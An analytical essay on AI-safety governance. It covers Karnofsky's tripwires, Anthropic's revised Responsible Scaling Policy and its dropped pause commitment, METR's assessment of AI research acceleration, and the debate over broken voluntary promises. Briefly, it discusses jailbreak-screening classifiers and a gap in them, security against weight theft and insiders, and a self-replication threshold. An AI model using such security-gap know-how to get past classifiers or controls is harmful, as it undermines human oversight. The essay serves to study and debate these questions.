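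This was a kind of early warning, because Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had observed the full effect. But the trigger was a forecast, whereas Karnofsky had wanted a test result. If METR was right that the July models may already have crossed the threshold, the declaration may also have come almost four months late. At twice the old pace, that delay would equal about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Meeting the threshold also didn't commit Anthropic to pause on its own, because the company had dropped that implied commitment in February 2026.

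Anyone comparing these claims has to watch what each one measures and what it takes as the normal pace:

| Source | What speeds up | Compared with | Size of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tripwire | AI capabilities | 2022 to 2024 | "Dramatic" |
| Forethought's proposal | Software progress | 2020 to 2023 | Twofold as a warning, threefold as the danger |
| Anthropic's policy | AI capabilities overall | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Twofold, observed or expected |
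| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Capabilities on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | About twofold, as a finding |

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes considerably more than doubling the pace of software progress, because overall progress also depends on computing power. Suppose software and computing power each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power keeps growing as before, software's contribution has to triple to three units for the total to reach four. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing power, it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5. Cotra arrived at the same range, about 2.5 to 3.

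If overall progress were twice as fast and the baselines were equivalent, Anthropic would therefore be well past Forethought's warning sign and close to Forethought's danger level. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same equal-shares calculation gives a software speed-up of 1.6, which is below the warning sign.

AI can also reach one form of Karnofsky's tripwire without reaching the other. Cotra assumed that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally to software progress, so speeding it up two- or threefold through labour alone would take four to nine times as much effective labour. She raised her estimate to about tenfold because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, but even a gain that large doesn't show that AI could replace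 the whole research team, which the first form of the tripwire requires.

### Who interprets the tests

Anthropic decided what the evidence meant in all three cases. It judged when its case for low weapons risk had failed, who could use Mythos Preview, and when its research had met the threshold. Outsiders could check the hacking claims best, because Epoch AI had public evidence to work from. Someone can demonstrate an exploit on real software, and a vendor can confirm a flaw before fixing it. Publishing detailed results on weapons advice could help the people the tests are meant to stop, and publishing evidence about faster AI research could help a developer's rivals.

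METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic described the aim as protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because spreading the methods behind a dangerous acceleration would make the danger worse. It also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence as a model gets closer to this tripwire.

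METR's terms of access reduced the problem by letting it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the published case is incomplete, but they have to trust METR about the rest. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report.

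The August risk report shows why such access matters. Without METR, the public would have known only that Anthropic put the speed-up below two, not how close to two its estimate was or that it thought the speed-up might already have passed two. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

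Even with better access, the tests themselves would still need to improve. On 20 November METR published its latest results on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

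## Acting on a warning, and what Karnofsky changed in 2026

A test result reduces risk only if someone responds to it. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that a developer without the necessary protections would probably have to pause development once it saw warning signs of a tripwire. In his example timetable, companies and other institutions would spend a year or two publishing voluntary commitments and learning which tests and protections were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would then become more important, and regulation based on the commitments that had worked might follow as soon as about two years after he wrote. Until then, a company that paused would be relying on its rivals to pause too.

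### The escape clause

In 2023, METR had proposed an exception to such commitments for cases where cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not. A developer could continue if it believed that the risks from other developers were "unacceptably high" and it had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

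Karnofsky suggested much looser wording in 2024, though he also referred readers to METR's. His wording let a developer stop adhering if someone outside the commitments "is close to building more capable models than ours". It didn't require anyone to find that the rival's models were dangerous, or the developer to admit that its own were. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because he expected the next generation of leading models to come from a few companies that had shown interest in if-then commitments. But in a close race, one uncommitted rival could satisfy the condition most of the time.

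Anthropic also loosened its own clause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to make a case to the US government for regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of invoking the clause.

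### What Anthropic replaced

Karnofsky had been pushing for a year for Anthropic to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he led the work. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

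The new policy has three main parts:

- **Industry-wide recommendations** set out what all leading developers should have to show at each threshold. For automated AI research, they should argue convincingly that even state-backed groups could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could either. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard alone.
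- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** lists Anthropic's own goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports** assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, must approve the report.

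Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, or with one whose precautions Anthropic cannot verify. An if-then commitment most needs to cover that kind of race, which is close to how Karnofsky described the industry in 2026.

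The change also goes further than the old escape clause. That April, Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the clause applied when another developer was passing a threshold without adequate protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic can be the first to do so.

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, but none of the amendments restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1 explicitly stated that the company was still free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and version 3.3 redefined the novel weapons threshold in terms of models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. Version 3.4 guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public version.

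### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky's first argument concerned the higher thresholds, which covered models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach these within two years. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. That would have set the company back badly and, he thought, brought little public benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capability or that protections were on track. He had felt this pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

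This is testimony from one employee with a family interest in the company, though it is unflattering to the company. It also exposes a weakness in the original design, because the company that interprets the tests has more reason not to find a warning when that warning would hurt it more.

Besides removing the penalty, another remedy is to give the decision to someone else. Karnofsky favoured outside review but thought it too experimental to require at lower capability levels. Few suitable organisations had no ties to Anthropic, and the company would have little recourse if a reviewer with access to its secrets judged it unfairly. The policy therefore requires a full external review only when a Risk Report both covers models past the automated-research threshold and is significantly redacted.

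In November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the automatic pause, Anthropic declared that it had met that threshold, which fits his account. But its models had also improved a great deal in that time, so the timing doesn't show that the lighter penalty led to the declaration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the declaration came late even without the threat of an automatic pause.

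His second argument was that Anthropic could not build the highest protections in time. He saw no plausible way to secure its models against state-backed attackers within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic supported this with a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged SL5, the top level on RAND's security scale, "currently not possible". The report supports the argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, for automated AI research. The claim that SL4 was out of reach rests mainly on Karnofsky's judgment.

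He also thought a lone pause would be a poor way to warn others. In the grey zone, Anthropic could not show outsiders that the danger was high, so he expected outsiders to think the company was deluded and rivals to see an opportunity. He argued that a company at the front of a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have been a credible signal and might have spurred action. They thought a report that admits unacceptable risk while justifying deployment would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances. He had written some of them down privately, but did not trust himself to turn them into a binding rule.

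Finally, he argued that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He said he would run five kilometres faster if he were trying to beat his personal record than if he were trying to beat the world record.

### His evidence from inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example was resistance to jailbreaks. He believed Anthropic's models had become harder to trick into giving weapons advice than they would have been without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that screen requests, largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep running costs low, deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, and persuade partners that also offered the models to adopt the classifiers. A published goal with the leadership's support gave all these people a reason to cooperate.

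Even here he was unsure that the result was worth the effort, and Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, which makes the success less complete. Still, the example supports the limited claim that a commitment can get a large company to do difficult work before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky worried that this focus had drawn effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security was meant to stop a sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that ASL-3 security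 no longer had to stop such insiders, and outsiders saw the requirement loosen just as it came into force. Anthropic said that the threats ASL-3 addressed did not warrant that protection.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, using an automated system. This suggests that the new approach of setting achievable goals can produce real work without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

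The company no longer has a standard based on the danger. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter of METR described the core question for such policies as which capabilities a developer is unprepared to handle safely. A roadmap based on what the company can achieve may not answer that question.

### What he withdrew and what he kept

| The 2024 case | Karnofsky's position in February 2026 |
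|---|---|
| A developer delays if its protections are not ready | Withdrawn as an advance promise by one company, but kept as a recommendation for the whole industry |
| The protections must be enough to keep the risk low | Kept for the industry, but replaced in a company's own plan by goals it can reach |
| Developers tie specific protections to specific capabilities in advance | Kept where the protections are well understood; for more advanced models, developers should instead argue that the risk is low |
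| A developer may continue if uncommitted rivals are catching up | Kept, and now closer to the normal rule than an exception |
| Voluntary practice prepares the way for audits and regulation | Kept, with more emphasis on measures companies already carry out |
| Voluntary commitments alone cannot keep the risk low | Kept |

Karnofsky still supported testing models early and preparing before a danger is certain, but he dropped the idea that a company should automatically halt when it gets a bad test result. He also admitted that METR's escape clause was based on overestimates of how much the world would learn about risk from tests, and of how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until it was proved safe.

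### The dispute over broken promises

Hardly anyone argued that Anthropic should pause simply because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic should never have published it. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and he wanted the company held to account for breaking its word.

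A LessWrong user called aysja wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its protections as it learned, not to remove the if-then structure, and that some had relied on that structure in making career decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply Mowshowitz reproduced, conceded that the company's early text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He said this deserved criticism and included himself among those who had acted poorly, but he thought the commitments had been meant to make regulation more likely.

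People most often cited a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the policy. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. In 2026 he said he had defended only the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. Habryka answered that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Hubinger's distinction fairly describes what he wrote, but someone deciding whether to trust the company would also have needed to know how easily it could change the conditions. Hubinger now thinks people should put less weight on the original case for RSPs, because it depended on regulation that he considers extremely unlikely.

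Karnofsky's record is better than the company's. Habryka said that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him about how weak the commitments were. Another commenter disagreed and pointed to the 2024 primer, which includes delay "if needed" in its definition of an if-then commitment and doesn't make that delay conditional on rivals. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always relied on policy action and had generally discussed escape clauses.

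The primer supports him on both points. It warns against expecting voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing, and it includes the clause. But it says only that early commitments "can" contain the clause, to deal with a problem he hoped was not imminent. A reader could reasonably have taken delay as the rule and the clause as a rare exception. Karnofsky had not reversed his view of how RSPs would reduce risk, but he had changed his mind about the value of writing such demanding commitments. He said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known how hard it would be to revise.

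Mowshowitz's more damaging objection to Karnofsky's complaint that people treated revision as dishonourable was that a voluntary promise has force mainly because people get angry when a company breaks it. The new roadmap also relies on social pressure, since Karnofsky expects embarrassment to push Anthropic towards its goals. If the company can revise those goals without embarrassment, they lose much of their force. Karnofsky answered that people should scrutinise revisions on their merits, and the policy says Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it.

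Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively to the change but later accepted it. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because relying on the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it added little to the risk. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argued that a company blaming a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

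Habryka thought the whole strategy had been a mistake. In 2023 he and others had wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already moving too fast and to seek direct limits, such as caps on the computing power used in training. Much of the AI safety community instead worked on tests and conditional commitments, which he said had since attracted even less political support than direct limits. A defender of RSPs replied that there had been almost no support for capping training runs either, and that the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities had at least changed what companies did. Habryka was right that competition would weaken the commitments, but that doesn't show that a campaign for direct limits would have succeeded.

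### Thresholds that have already passed

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* responds to this kind of erosion by proposing that developers honour the conditions they would have set in 2020. Developers would pause until safety researchers had agreed on the right protections and companies had put them in place. The post argues that the time to stop is when a system looks potentially dangerous, so it doesn't matter much whether a model has definitely passed a milestone.

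Anthropic has moved a threshold in its own policy. In 2023, the policy tied stronger protections to early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing because it had concluded that capabilities at the original level did not need ASL-3 protections. That may have been sensible, since Anthropic had set the original threshold while it was still working out the threat. But a company can make the same argument each time a model gets close to a threshold.

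The retroactive rule prevents this, but in a way that also rules out learning. Some of its hypothetical conditions, such as "some degree of agentic capabilities", would also fail Karnofsky's first criterion for a tripwire, which is a plausible account of how the capability endangers society. A better safeguard would require a developer to justify to outsiders any loosening of its commitments before it knows whether its next model will cross the tripwire.

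### What the law requires

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under certain circumstances. One commenter objected that the European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, already does something similar. Under the code's Measure 4.2, a company goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable".

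The commenter is more convincing about pausing. The measure lets a developer go ahead only after a finding that the risk is acceptable, so a developer in the grey zone cannot continue merely because nobody has proved the model dangerous. Karnofsky's case is stronger on specific protections, because the measure sets a standard for risk and does not prescribe a particular defence for a particular capability. The developer also makes the initial finding, using methods much like those of an RSP, so the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic could return as pressure to find a risk acceptable.

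California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit his claim better. They require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the same commenter noted that developers must also follow them. If a framework included a promise to pause, the law could help enforce it, but neither law requires such a promise. Anthropic's public documents for meeting these requirements include a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its RSP, so it could drop the pause commitment from the RSP and still have a framework to follow. Regulation has arrived about when Karnofsky imagined in 2024, but the US laws require companies to describe their precautions and do not set a point at which they must stop.

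### A pause without a commitment

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of an RSP. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally, so the announcement doesn't refute him. But it shows that a company can hold back products without an if-then commitment forcing it to. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether this pause would qualify.

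In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive also proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps the company had taken towards them (Amodei, 2026). This partly meets Williams and Freund's call for advocacy, though a proposal from one company still leaves its rivals free to continue.
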